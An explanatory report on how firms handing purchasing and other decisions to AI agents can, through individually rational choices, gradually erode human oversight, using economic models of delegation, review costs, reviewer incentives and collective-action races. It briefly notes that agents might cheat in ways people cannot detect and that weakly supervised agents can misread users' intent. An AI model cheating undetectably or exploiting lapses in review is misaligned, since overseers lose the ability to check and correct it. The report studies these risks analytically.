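# Why handing work and decisions to machines can be rational for each actor and still erode human control

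## What it means to hand work to machines, and what control is

Delegation means letting another party do a task or make a decision on one's behalf. People delegate to employees, lawyers and elected governments, and also to machines. A farmer who buys a tractor hands over work that horses and labourers used to do, but still decides what to plant. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, can also take over some of the decisions.

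A person, firm or state usually gains by handing work to a more effective machine. But if nearly all of them do so, people may collectively lose the ability to steer the systems they depend on, though nobody chose that result. Some researchers think whole societies could lose influence this way, step by step and without a sudden takeover. This thesis is called gradual disempowerment. Others hold that people who delegate remain in control, and still others that delegation benefits people whether or not they keep control. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "control", which can mean several things even within one firm's purchasing department.

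### From advice to unattended buying

Suppose a biscuit maker needs a carton supplier. At first, a buyer asks an AI model which suppliers might suit, calls a few of them and signs a contract. A year later, an AI agent finds the suppliers and negotiates, stopping only for the buyer's signature. Later still, the firm lets the agent place any order under a set sum without approval, and the buyer looks through a log once a month.

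Firms can already buy in all of these ways. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a marketplace for business software, and in November 2026 it introduced tools that let AI agents find products, review contract terms and make purchases. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reported that a company can give an agent a budget and set rules for which purchases go to a person. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge, told Shao that some customers may want "a human handoff on everything" while others let agents buy certain categories alone. An agent working on a website could then choose a sign-in service, start a free trial and pay for a month without waiting for anyone. Yanchyshyn gave speed as the reason for letting agents buy. An executive at the compliance company Vanta expected agents to take over small, frequent purchases and people to stay involved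 in deals of seven figures or more.

Companies first handed machines the small purchases that nobody was negotiating. Fortune (2021) described Pactum, a start-up whose software negotiated for Walmart with the "long tail" of suppliers, whose contracts are too small to justify a human negotiator's time. Vladimir Keil, head of the purchasing-agent start-up Lio, gave the same explanation in an interview summarised by 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. He said large companies did not bother to negotiate purchases under $50,000, so even a mediocre machine negotiator was better than none. A firm that hands these purchases to a machine gives up no control, because it was not exercising any over them before.

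By Keil's account, customers began by approving the agent's proposal in every round of a negotiation. As they came to trust it, they let it negotiate alone, first over thousands of dollars, then over tens and hundreds of thousands, though engineers stay involved in contracts worth hundreds of millions. This is a seller's account of its own customers, but it fits with PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms. However, according to CNews' *Бизнес использует ИИ в закупках, но не готов доверить ему выбор поставщиков* (2026), a Russian report, over 75% of companies do not consider handing AI the whole purchasing cycle.

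How much work to hand over is a choice that better technology does not settle. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role that remains for the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs a sign-off, and an observer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. The carton buyer starts as an operator and ends up close to an observer. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can pick any of these levels for an agent of given ability, since even a very capable agent can stop and ask before every action. If they are right, the pressure to remove people from decisions has to come from the time and effort it takes to answer the agent, and from what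 competitors do, rather than from better machines alone.

### Doing, deciding and shaping

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that delegating a task not only divides up labour but also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. Delegation therefore differs from specialisation, in which each party does only part of the work and gets the rest from others. A biscuit maker that buys its cartons is specialising, even if its own staff choose every supplier. If it lets an AI agent choose the suppliers, it is delegating a decision, and it may then specialise further by keeping its bakers but not its negotiators.

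In this report, human control means people's practical ability to set a system's goals, check what it does, and correct or stop it. For the carton buyer, this means writing the budget and the criteria, reading the contracts, cancelling a bad one and withdrawing the agent's permission. The ability has to be practical because a right to cancel does little good if the contract binds for three years, or if nobody left in the firm knows another supplier. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability and reversibility among the features of a task that should determine how freely one delegates it. A long supply contract, unlike a free software trial, may be hard to check and hard to undo.

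When people hand work to machines, one party may do the work, another may hold the right to decide, and a third may actually shape the outcome. Who fills each role changes from stage to stage.

| Stage | Does the work | Holds the right to decide | Shapes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The buyer, with some help | The buyer | Mostly the buyer; the machine through what it mentions |
| Approval | The machine | The buyer | The machine, wherever the buyer does not check |
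| Unattended buying | The machine | The firm, which can withdraw the permission | The machine, within the firm's rules |

### The manager and the shortlist

Economists describe the gap between the last two columns as the difference between formal and real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss holds formal authority, and a subordinate looks into possible projects and recommends one. For example, the boss could be a purchasing manager and the subordinate a machine that ranks suppliers.

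The manager can study the suppliers, which takes time. With probability E she learns what each is worth, and she then picks the best one, worth B to the firm. The machine learns what they are worth with probability e. If the manager has learned nothing, she takes the machine's recommendation, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the machine's favourite serves her aims. Her expected payoff is

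E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of studying.

She has good reason to approve the recommended supplier without checking it. It has a positive expected value, whereas some suppliers are so bad that picking one at random would be worse than buying nothing. Aghion and Tirole write that a poorly informed boss "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal.

In an invented example, the manager studies one shortlist in ten well enough to identify the best choice herself. The machine has the information it needs about the suppliers 95% of the time, and the option it recommends is worth 90% of the best one. She then follows its recommendation on about 86% of purchases, and the firm gets about 87% of the greatest possible value. If she mastered half the shortlists instead, the firm would get about 93%. She is right not to do the extra reading unless those six points are worth more than the effort it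 takes. The marginal gain from more study is B × (1 − eα), which shrinks as the machine becomes better informed (e) and better suited to her aims (α). So as the machine improves, she gains less by checking it, and more real authority passes to it without any laziness on her part.

How much this harms the manager depends on α, which measures how well the machine serves her. If α is high, she loses little by following the machine. If α falls, a manager who has stopped reading shortlists will find it hard to notice.

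Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency move real authority to the subordinate, and both are common in purchasing. In a survey that Shao cites, 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest source of delay after they had chosen a vendor, and one such review can cover 50 to 60 requirements. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an essay by a technology executive, describes a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers and a close deadline. Challenging the ranking takes extra work, so deferring to it becomes routine. The essay offers no measurements, but it describes the same mechanism as Aghion and Tirole's model. Machines can also make checking easier. The compliance company Drata has an agent that checks a vendor's documents against each requirement and quotes the passage behind each conclusion, so that a reviewer can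 verify it quickly. This lowers the verification cost, the time and money it takes to check a machine's work, and gives managers reason to check more.

The model fits machines badly in one respect. Aghion and Tirole see it as a main benefit of delegating that a subordinate with more authority has more reason to gather information. This incentive doesn't affect software, but it does affect the people who work beside it. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans study a principal who can give a decision to either a human or an AI. The AI's choice may match the principal's aims more closely, but a principal who wants the human to keep learning about the options is more likely to leave the decision with the human. A firm that values knowledgeable buyers therefore has a selfish reason to limit what it delegates to software.

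*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a test for laboratories that can also be used to judge whether the manager's signature amounts to control. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation.

The vendor may still constrain a manager who passes that test with her own machine. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation". The firm delegates to a model whose limits the vendor set in training, and it can rewrite the model's instructions but cannot change that training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the vendor trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave a legitimate reason to. A firm therefore settles some trade-offs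 when it chooses a vendor, unless it hosts and trains a model itself.

When an AI agent shops for someone, what it buys can depend on which model it uses and how the options are presented. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues let several models choose from the same eight products in a mock online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it only about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, purchases shifted substantially between products, though no customer had asked for anything different. Whoever arranges the options also has influence. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), buying agents took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, so a supplier could win by answering fastest. Those models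 are now old, and a later test, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), found a weaker preference for whatever came first, with AI shoppers choosing the first-listed product in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials.

The number of actions people approve does not measure how much control they have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of plans. This is a company's evidence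 about its own product, and a programmer can test code more easily than a buyer can test a supplier's promises. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) also acknowledges that less oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users intend. Still, the figures suggest that dropping an approval does not always mean losing control.

### Rational for the chooser

A choice is individually rational if it is the best one for the chooser, given the chooser's aims and information. It need not be wise or good for everyone. Suppose a purchasing manager lets an agent place small orders after a year in which its suggestions turned out well. Her choice is rational even if the agent buys from a fraudster the next week. It is also rational if her bonus depends on speed, even though the firm would have done better with slower, more careful buying. Refusing to use an agent may be just as rational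 for a firm that cannot judge the agent's work or that would suffer badly from one wrong contract.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser. If the biscuit maker stops training negotiators, other firms that used to hire them away bear part of the loss. A collective-action problem arises when each actor's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Firms might all prefer that everyone take three weeks to vet a new supplier, even though each gains by being the one that takes an afternoon.

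### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case that sensible delegation can erode human control runs as follows.

1. The machine does the task better or more cheaply than people do.
2. The adopter keeps most of the gain.
3. Part of the lost control is a cost that other people bear, or that arrives later.
4. Rivals force the pace, so that holding back alone is expensive.
5. The result is hard to reverse.

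The first two steps make the handover rational for the adopter. The third makes what is good for the adopter now differ from what is good for everyone over time. The fourth puts those who hold back at a disadvantage, even if they see this conflict, and the fifth makes a mistake last. People who think delegation leaves humans in charge mostly dispute steps 3 and 5, because they expect adopters to notice lost control and take it back. Those who think delegation benefits people anyway can accept all five steps and reply that the gains are worth more than the control.

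Each step needs a different kind of evidence. The best test of the first step is to give people and machines the same task and include the cost of checking. Pactum claims a 2.8% to 6.8% gain in profitability on each Walmart supplier deal, which is some evidence, but Pactum is the seller. The cost of checking can cancel out a gain of that size. Seema Amble, a partner at the investment firm a16z, noted in the interview with Keil that people may still have to review all the output of a system with 70% to 80% accuracy.

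Step 2 is to trace where the money goes after adoption by examining the profits of early and late adopters, the prices their customers pay and the fees AI vendors charge. If competition soon passes the gain to customers, adopters benefit only briefly, but those who don't adopt are still penalized.

The third step is the hardest to observe, because the harms fall on others or have yet to appear. Useful evidence would include tests of people's skills after they have delegated work for some time, and records of failures that hit many parties at once because they all relied on the same model.

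Step 4 would be supported by evidence that firms adopt faster when their rivals do, with the benefits to themselves unchanged, or by firms saying they would prefer a slower pace if others kept to it. Fast adoption alone is not enough, since firms may simply like the product. Yanchyshyn's remark that "people can't wait three months" for new tools describes competitive pressure, but Yanchyshyn sells a remedy for it. In the CNews report, three-quarters of firms rule out full delegation, which suggests that any such pressure has not yet overcome their reluctance.

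Attempts to take work back from machines test step 5. It would be evidence against the step if a firm withdrew its agent's permissions and had competent human buyers at work within a month, and evidence for it if the firm found it had nobody left who could negotiate.

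## Why one actor gains by handing over work and decisions

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop. An untrained man working alone, he wrote, could perhaps make one pin in a day and certainly not twenty. Ten men who split the job into about eighteen operations made more than 48,000 a day, or 4,800 each. Smith gave three reasons. Practice makes a worker quicker at a single operation, nobody loses time switching between jobs, and people who repeat one simple operation all day tend to look for a device that will do it for them. He gave the example of a boy who opened and closed a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play.

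In Book V of the same work, however, Smith argued that people who spend their lives on a few simple operations have no occasion to use their understanding and so lose the habit of it. He thought they end up unable to judge even the great interests of their own country. As a remedy, he wanted the state to help pay for basic schooling. Machines could ease this problem by taking over the repetitive operations and leaving people the broader ones. They could also make it worse by taking over the judging, since people may then be left with the narrow operations and abilities tend to fade when people stop using them.

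Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people divide up work, since a village cannot keep a full-time porter busy. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy disagreed in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992). A big city has many paediatricians with much the same skills competing for the same patients, although its market is large enough for each to specialise further. Becker and Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually sets the limit first. In their model, each member of a team produces

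B(H, n) − C(n),

where n is the number of specialists, H is the general state of knowledge, B is the benefit of dividing the work and C is the cost of coordinating it. Specialists have to explain things to each other, and some will shirk or pursue their own interests. A team should keep adding specialists until one more would add as much to C as to B. If coordination gets cheaper, the best team divides its work more finely.

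AI agents may make delegation cheaper. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can try to design agents with no incentive to shirk, though agents might also cheat in ways that people cannot detect. It also describes Zhong's model of a chain of workers, each of whom may correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. In the best order, the worker who corrects the most errors for each one they introduce goes last. The paper says that, as of 2025, this would probably be a person. But the same rule would give the final say to a machine if it had a better ratio of corrections to new errors.

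### Who should do what

People still have something useful to do when a machine is better at everything. David Ricardo made the equivalent point about trade in 1817. In his example, Portugal needed fewer workers than England to make either cloth or wine, yet both countries gained if England made the cloth and Portugal made the wine. Each had a comparative advantage in one product, meaning that it gave up less of the other product to make it than its trading partner would have.

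Suppose the biscuit maker's purchasing office has to analyse suppliers and draft contracts. In an hour, a machine can make 10 analyses or 20 drafts, and a person can make 1 analysis or 4 drafts. An analysis therefore takes the machine as long as 2 drafts and the person as long as 4, so the machine should analyse and the person should draft.

If the person and the machine each split the hour evenly between analyses and drafts, they produce 5.5 analyses and 12 drafts. If the person only drafts, the machine can make the same 5.5 analyses in 33 minutes and spend the other 27 on drafts. Together they then produce 13 drafts, one more than before, in the same hour.

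However, the theory does not imply that people keep making the decisions. In this office the machine studies the suppliers, and in Aghion and Tirole's model whoever studies the options has much of the real authority. If a new version of the machine could write 50 drafts an hour, it would give up 5 drafts for each analysis, and the analysis should go back to the person. The person would then regain influence over which suppliers the firm uses, but only because the machine had become faster at drafting. Comparative advantage depends on relative speeds, regardless of how important a task is for control.

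The gain to the person can also be very small. The machine can produce the person's hourly output of 4 drafts in 12 minutes. If the firm can rent unlimited machine time for $5 an hour, it will pay the person at most $1 an hour for drafting. The person still has a comparative advantage but cannot live on that wage. This cap rises if machine time is scarce, because other users then bid up its price. If the machine belongs to a vendor without competitors, the vendor can raise its fee until it takes most of the firm's gain.

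*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's concern that people may lose influence even as they become richer. Access to AI probably increases people's absolute wealth, but they also care about their share of influence over the future, which can still fall.

People may keep some work for other reasons. Customers sometimes want a human to have done it, which is why chess between humans still draws audiences although computers play far better. Many people also think that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal. Tastes may change as the machines' work improves, and someone who wants human judges because they explain their rulings better has no objection left once a machine explains them better. The objection that a person ought to decide however good the machine is would remain, and it is the only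 one of these reasons that concerns decisions in particular.

### When checking pays

A firm that delegates a decision can still check the result. Whether it gains by doing so depends on four numbers: the machine's error rate (p), the share of errors that a reviewer catches (q), the loss from each error (L) and the cost of a review (r). A review is worth its cost only if

p × q × L > r.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors, each error costs the firm $1,000, and each review costs $20. If the machine gets 5% of orders wrong, a review prevents $40 in losses on average, so the firm should check every order. If the machine improves until it gets only 1% wrong, a review prevents $8 in losses on average, so the firm should stop checking. The break-even error rate is 2.5%.

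The firm can drop its reviewer without being careless. Unchecked errors cost it $50 per order with the worse machine but only $10 with the better one. The firm is better off with the better machine and no reviewer than it was before.

This calculation counts only the firm's own losses. Suppose each bad order also costs other people $9,000, perhaps because faulty cartons spoil food that shops have already paid for. At an error rate of 1%, a $20 review would then save $80 in total, but only $8 of that would go to the firm. The other $72 is an externality, which a sensible firm will ignore unless somebody makes it pay.

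The firm also has to know p, which it learns largely by checking orders. It could review a sample instead of every order. With 1,000 orders a month, reviewing one in fifty costs $400 a month. At an error rate of 1%, the firm would find about one error every six months this way. If the rate then rose to 5%, it would find a little under one a month, so it may take a month or two to notice the change, while unreviewed errors cost it nearly $50,000 a month. Sampling is a cheap way to guard against a slow rise in errors, but it works less well when the rise is sudden.

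*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts raise the cost of verifying the work. For example, a buyer may need three years to find out whether a three-year supply contract was a good one. The paper predicts that firms will deploy unverified work rather than wait for people to check it, and that hidden risks will build up as a result.

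That conclusion depends on r, the cost of a review, staying high. If a tool that gathers the evidence behind each recommendation cuts that cost from $20 to $5, review is worth paying for again at an error rate of 1%. Whether review remains worthwhile therefore depends on whether errors become rarer faster than reviews become cheaper. The answer probably differs a great deal between computer code that a programmer can run and a supplier's promise that can be tested only by waiting. If the cheaper reviewer is a machine, the firm has also delegated part of the checking.

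### Paying someone to watch a reliable machine

So far we have assumed that the firm can buy a review for $20. In practice, it may pay a reviewer who signs off without checking the work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025), of the Wharton business school, studied how a firm can motivate a person to oversee a machine that rarely fails. They found that the firm has to pay more for vigilance as the machine becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

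The firm often cannot see how carefully a reviewer reads. Suppose it sees only whether an order turned out well, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one that did. Careful reading takes effort that the reviewer values at $20, and raises the chance of a good result by p × q. If the bonus is less than $20 ÷ (p × q), the reviewer does better to sign without reading.

| Machine's error rate | Value of a review to the firm | Smallest bonus that makes reading worthwhile |
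|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $500 |
| 1% | $8 | $2,500 |
| 0.1% | $0.80 | $25,000 |

At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who approves orders without checking them still collects the $500 on 95% of them, while a careful reviewer collects it on 99%. The firm would spend $495 per order on a check that saves it $40, and nearly all of that money would reward the reviewer for the machine's accuracy. The firm will therefore give up on review, even though review would be worth its true cost of $20.

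Fining employees for missed errors would cost the firm far less than paying bonuses for good results, because it would seldom have to collect the fines. But employees can rarely afford such large fines, and employment law often restricts them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, assume that pay cannot fall below zero and prove a more general version of the result. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, do not remove the problem as long as pay depends only on accuracy. The minimum payment that Yin and colleagues prove for these schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but it still has no upper limit.

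They also propose planting errors. The firm makes the machine give wrong answers on a small random share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. In the carton example, the firm could plant errors in 5% of orders and pay $500 for each catch. A careful reviewer would catch planted errors in 4% of orders, so the firm would pay an average of $20 per order, which is exactly what the effort costs. This average stays the same however good the machine becomes. The planted errors must look like the machine's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the planted ones and ignore the rest.

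Planting errors lets the firm keep reviewers attentive at a reasonable cost, but the review can still cost more than it saves. At an error rate of 1%, a $20 review saves only $8 even with planted errors. A firm that considers only its own costs will use the method where real errors are fairly common or very expensive, and will let the machine work without review elsewhere.

A firm does have other choices. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists delaying adoption, relying on the AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier study of recruiters, contains a model with the same implication, in which a better algorithm can worsen joint results because people put in less effort. A firm could therefore have a selfish reason to prefer the weaker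 machine, but only while the person still improves the results. A firm under pressure to cut costs may well find it simpler to remove the reviewer.

Wharton's summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a version of this idea in a fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, and they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites the experiment as showing that handing everything to the AI beat combining people with AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people.

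Having people review only the cases the AI is unsure about directs their attention to where errors are common, but it leaves the confident cases unchecked. If the AI is confidently wrong about a certain kind of supplier, a purchasing office that works this way will not find out from its reviewers.

### When the worker does the delegating

In many workplaces, employees rather than the firm decide how much to delegate. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort. The employer also cares about success, but it gains and loses more from the result than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

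The paper's example shows how the interests of a worker and an employer can differ. The worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, and each point of effort by the worker takes 0.3 points from the employer. If the task takes 2 points of effort and the worker is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile, handing it over saves the worker 2 points of effort and loses 1.4 in expected results, a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 in expected results and saves 0.6 on effort, a net loss of 2. A worker who is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI can therefore still do better by delegating.

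In the basic model, the worker delegates all of a task or none of it, because each extra bit of delegation brings the same gain or loss as the one before. A worker only slightly slower than a colleague may therefore hand over everything while the colleague still works by hand. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount of delegation, workers move more gradually from doing the task themselves to delegating it, but they still delegate too much from the employer's point of view.

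A better machine can make this worse. Suppose another worker in the same example is also a poor checker, but the task takes this worker only 1 point of effort. With the original AI, this worker does the task by hand, since delegating would lose 1.4 to save 1. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7, and the worker switches. The employer now loses 1.3 in results and saves 0.3 on effort, so it is a point worse off after an upgrade it may have paid for. The danger is greatest when the AI is good enough that people want to delegate to it but still worse than they are at the task. If the AI became better than the worker, the conflict would disappear in this example, because both sides would gain from the handover.

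A slow worker who is good at catching the AI's mistakes can become more valuable with AI than without it. Huang and colleagues therefore expect that being able to verify work will matter more than doing it quickly.

They also show how to fit the model to data on doctors reading chest X-rays, though they present this as an illustration rather than a test. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 39.5% and spent about a third less time per case. These figures cover only 38 cases and one person, so the drop in accuracy could be chance, but they fit the model's prediction that the worker saves time while the hospital gets worse readings.

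An employer that can see whether workers check output can pay them directly for checking, and in the model this leads more workers to check. Bonuses for good results are less dependable because the same bonus affects workers differently.

### Private reasons to keep control

A firm has its own reasons to keep a machine under control, because the machine's mistakes lead to refunds, lost customers and lawsuits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that people can control. They predict that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". If they are right, market forces would do much to keep people in control, and regulation would reinforce those forces.

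Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously, had the best safety results and came to lead the market. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these commercial results. The sample is small, at four companies counting Tesla, and some of the pressure to be careful came from the threat that regulators would revoke a licence. Still, the cases count against the claim that competition always rewards the least careful firm.

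They also answer the worry that nobody will pay people to check a reliable machine. They write that approving every action is an extreme form of oversight that either turns into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe alternative. They expect firms to rely instead on audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks unusual, and circuit breakers that halt a system automatically. Firms can also limit what an agent has access to and make its actions reversible. A purchasing agent with a spending cap and a 30-day cancellation clause needs much less watching. In the checking sum, the cap and the clause reduce L, while monitoring spreads r over many orders.

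Organisations usually try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a machine that followed orders too literally would fail early and do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that firms will always be tempted to let AI complete bigger tasks end to end, but they expect the loss of legibility and control to deter firms from doing so. They predict that more and more human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

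Firms may also hold back from handing over decisions to keep their staff making an effort, the reason Athey and colleagues gave. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* gives the example of personnel managers, who might work less hard at finding good candidates.

Law and insurance can make the firm count other people's losses as well as its own. If the biscuit maker has to compensate the shops for their $9,000, a review at an error rate of 1% is worth $80 to it, so it will check. An insurer that covers the loss also benefits from reviews and can offer lower premiums to firms that review orders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes tying premiums to safety standards and certification, and compares this to car insurers' discounts for safe drivers. A premium also turns the risk of a rare disaster into a regular bill, which managers are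 less likely to ignore.

These incentives work only if someone can trace the harm and hold the right party liable. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 recorded AI incidents, found that accountability did not necessarily increase when a responsible party could be identified. The law can also assign blame to the wrong party. According to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, negligence is the main legal means of enforcing a duty to oversee AI. If a rule demands oversight that no human can reliably perform, the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" for defects in the system. A firm might then keep a person in the loop mostly to absorb the blame, and that person would have formal authority but very little control.

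Narayanan and Kapoor's argument conflicts less with Bastani and Cachon's than it first appears to. Error-prone AI often hurts its owner, which gives the owner a strong reason to control it. When failures are rare, the owner's reason to pay for vigilance depends on how bad a failure would be and who would bear the harm. A company should therefore have a strong incentive to control an AI that flies aircraft, because one failure can ruin the company. It should have less incentive to control an AI that makes thousands of small choices whose bad effects are slight, delayed or spread over many people.

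Narayanan and Kapoor themselves leave military AI out of their analysis and name cases where private incentives failed. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines competed at the expense of safety because they could pass the costs on to workers and customers, until regulation made the companies bear them. Their recent example is social media, where companies have had less to fear because researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do, whereas people can usually tell after a car crash whether the product failed. When TikTok's feed of recommended videos took off, its competitors were under pressure to rely more on recommendations in their own feeds.

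## How separate sensible choices can leave everyone worse off

Firms can pass costs on to each other as well as to workers and customers. When they all do so, each may lose more than it saves, even though each made the best choice open to it.

In an example with invented numbers, ten biscuit makers in one region can each gain $1 million a year by handing their purchasing to an AI agent. The firms share a pool of experienced buyers who move from job to job, know the suppliers and can step in when an agent goes wrong. Each time a firm delegates, this pool shrinks, and the lost control costs the ten firms $4 million a year in total, or $400,000 each.

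A firm that delegates gains 1 and bears 0.4 of the harm it causes, so delegating leaves it 0.6 better off whatever the others do. If no other firm delegates, it ends the year at 0.6 instead of 0. If the other nine all delegate, the harm they cause it totals 3.6, so it ends at −3 if it delegates and −3.6 if it doesn't. Delegating is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for the firm regardless of what the others choose. But if all ten delegate, each ends at −3, when each would have ended at 0 if none had delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant strategy leaves all of them worse off than mutual restraint would. It can happen even if every firm foresees the −3, because each still does best by delegating.

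The result depends on the number of firms, N, and the total harm that each handover does to them, h. A firm delegates if its gain of 1 is larger than its own share of the harm, h/N. If they all delegate, each ends up worse off when h is larger than 1. Both conditions hold when h is between 1 and N.

| Firms | Total harm per handover | A firm's net gain from delegating | Each firm's result if all delegate | What happens |
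|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | −0.33 | −3 | Nobody delegates |
| 5 | 4 | 0.2 | −3 | All delegate and lose |
| 10 | 4 | 0.6 | −3 | All delegate and lose |
| 100 | 4 | 0.96 | −3 | All delegate and lose |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.2 | All delegate and gain |
| 10 | 12 | −0.2 | −11 | Nobody delegates |

Adding firms makes them more likely to reach the final result, because each one feels less of the harm it does, but it does not make that result worse. A very large harm can protect them, since even a tenth of 12 is enough to deter a firm. Moderate harms are the dangerous ones, because they add up to a lot while each firm feels little of the harm it causes.

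It also matters who bears the harm. Suppose only a fifth of it falls on the ten firms and the rest on their customers and neighbours. If all the firms delegate, each gains 1, loses 0.8 and ends up ahead by 0.2, while the outsiders lose 32 in total. The firms then have no collective-action problem, and only the outsiders have a reason to want an agreement to hold back.

### Layoffs and lost customers

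In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) analyze a similar game in which firms lose customers rather than control. In their model, N identical firms sell the same product at the same price. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each firm automates the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to fit into the business, at a rate set by a friction parameter k.

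Each automated task puts one worker out of a job. The worker replaces a share η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore takes

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

out of the industry's sales. Since the firms split the sales equally, the firm that did the automating loses only ℓ/N. It keeps automating until the difficulty of the next task uses up what is left of the saving. The share of tasks it automates is

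(s − ℓ/N) / k.

If the firms could choose one rate together to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole loss, and the rate would be

(s − ℓ) / k.

In an example with seven firms, the wage is 1, the AI cost is 0.3 and the friction is 1. If workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30% of a lost wage, each automated task removes 0.35 of spending (ℓ). Each firm then automates 65% of its tasks, although the joint optimum is 35%. Suppose one firm went from 35% to 65% while the others stayed at 35%. For every task it started with, it would gain 0.045 and its six rivals would lose a combined 0.09.

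At 65% automation, workers' income falls to 54.5% of its original level, compared with 75.5% at the joint optimum. Owners still make 0.016 more profit per task than they did before AI, but they could have made 0.061 more, so in this case the race costs them about three-quarters of their possible gain.

Automation can leave firms poorer if AI is easy to install but saves little. Suppose there is no friction and AI costs 0.8 per task. A firm that automates a task then saves 0.2 and bears only 0.05 of the lost sales. As in the biscuit makers' game, every firm automates everything, and each ends up 0.15 per task worse off than before AI.

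More competition widens the gap because it dilutes each firm's share of the loss. With the original numbers, a monopolist would bear every lost sale and automate 35%. Two firms would automate 52.5% each, seven would automate 65%, and a very large number would approach 70%, twice the joint optimum. More productive AI makes this worse. If a machine also produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals by automating further. When all of them do it, the market shares stay where they were. (Willard Cochrane's technology treadmill describes a related race among farmers.)

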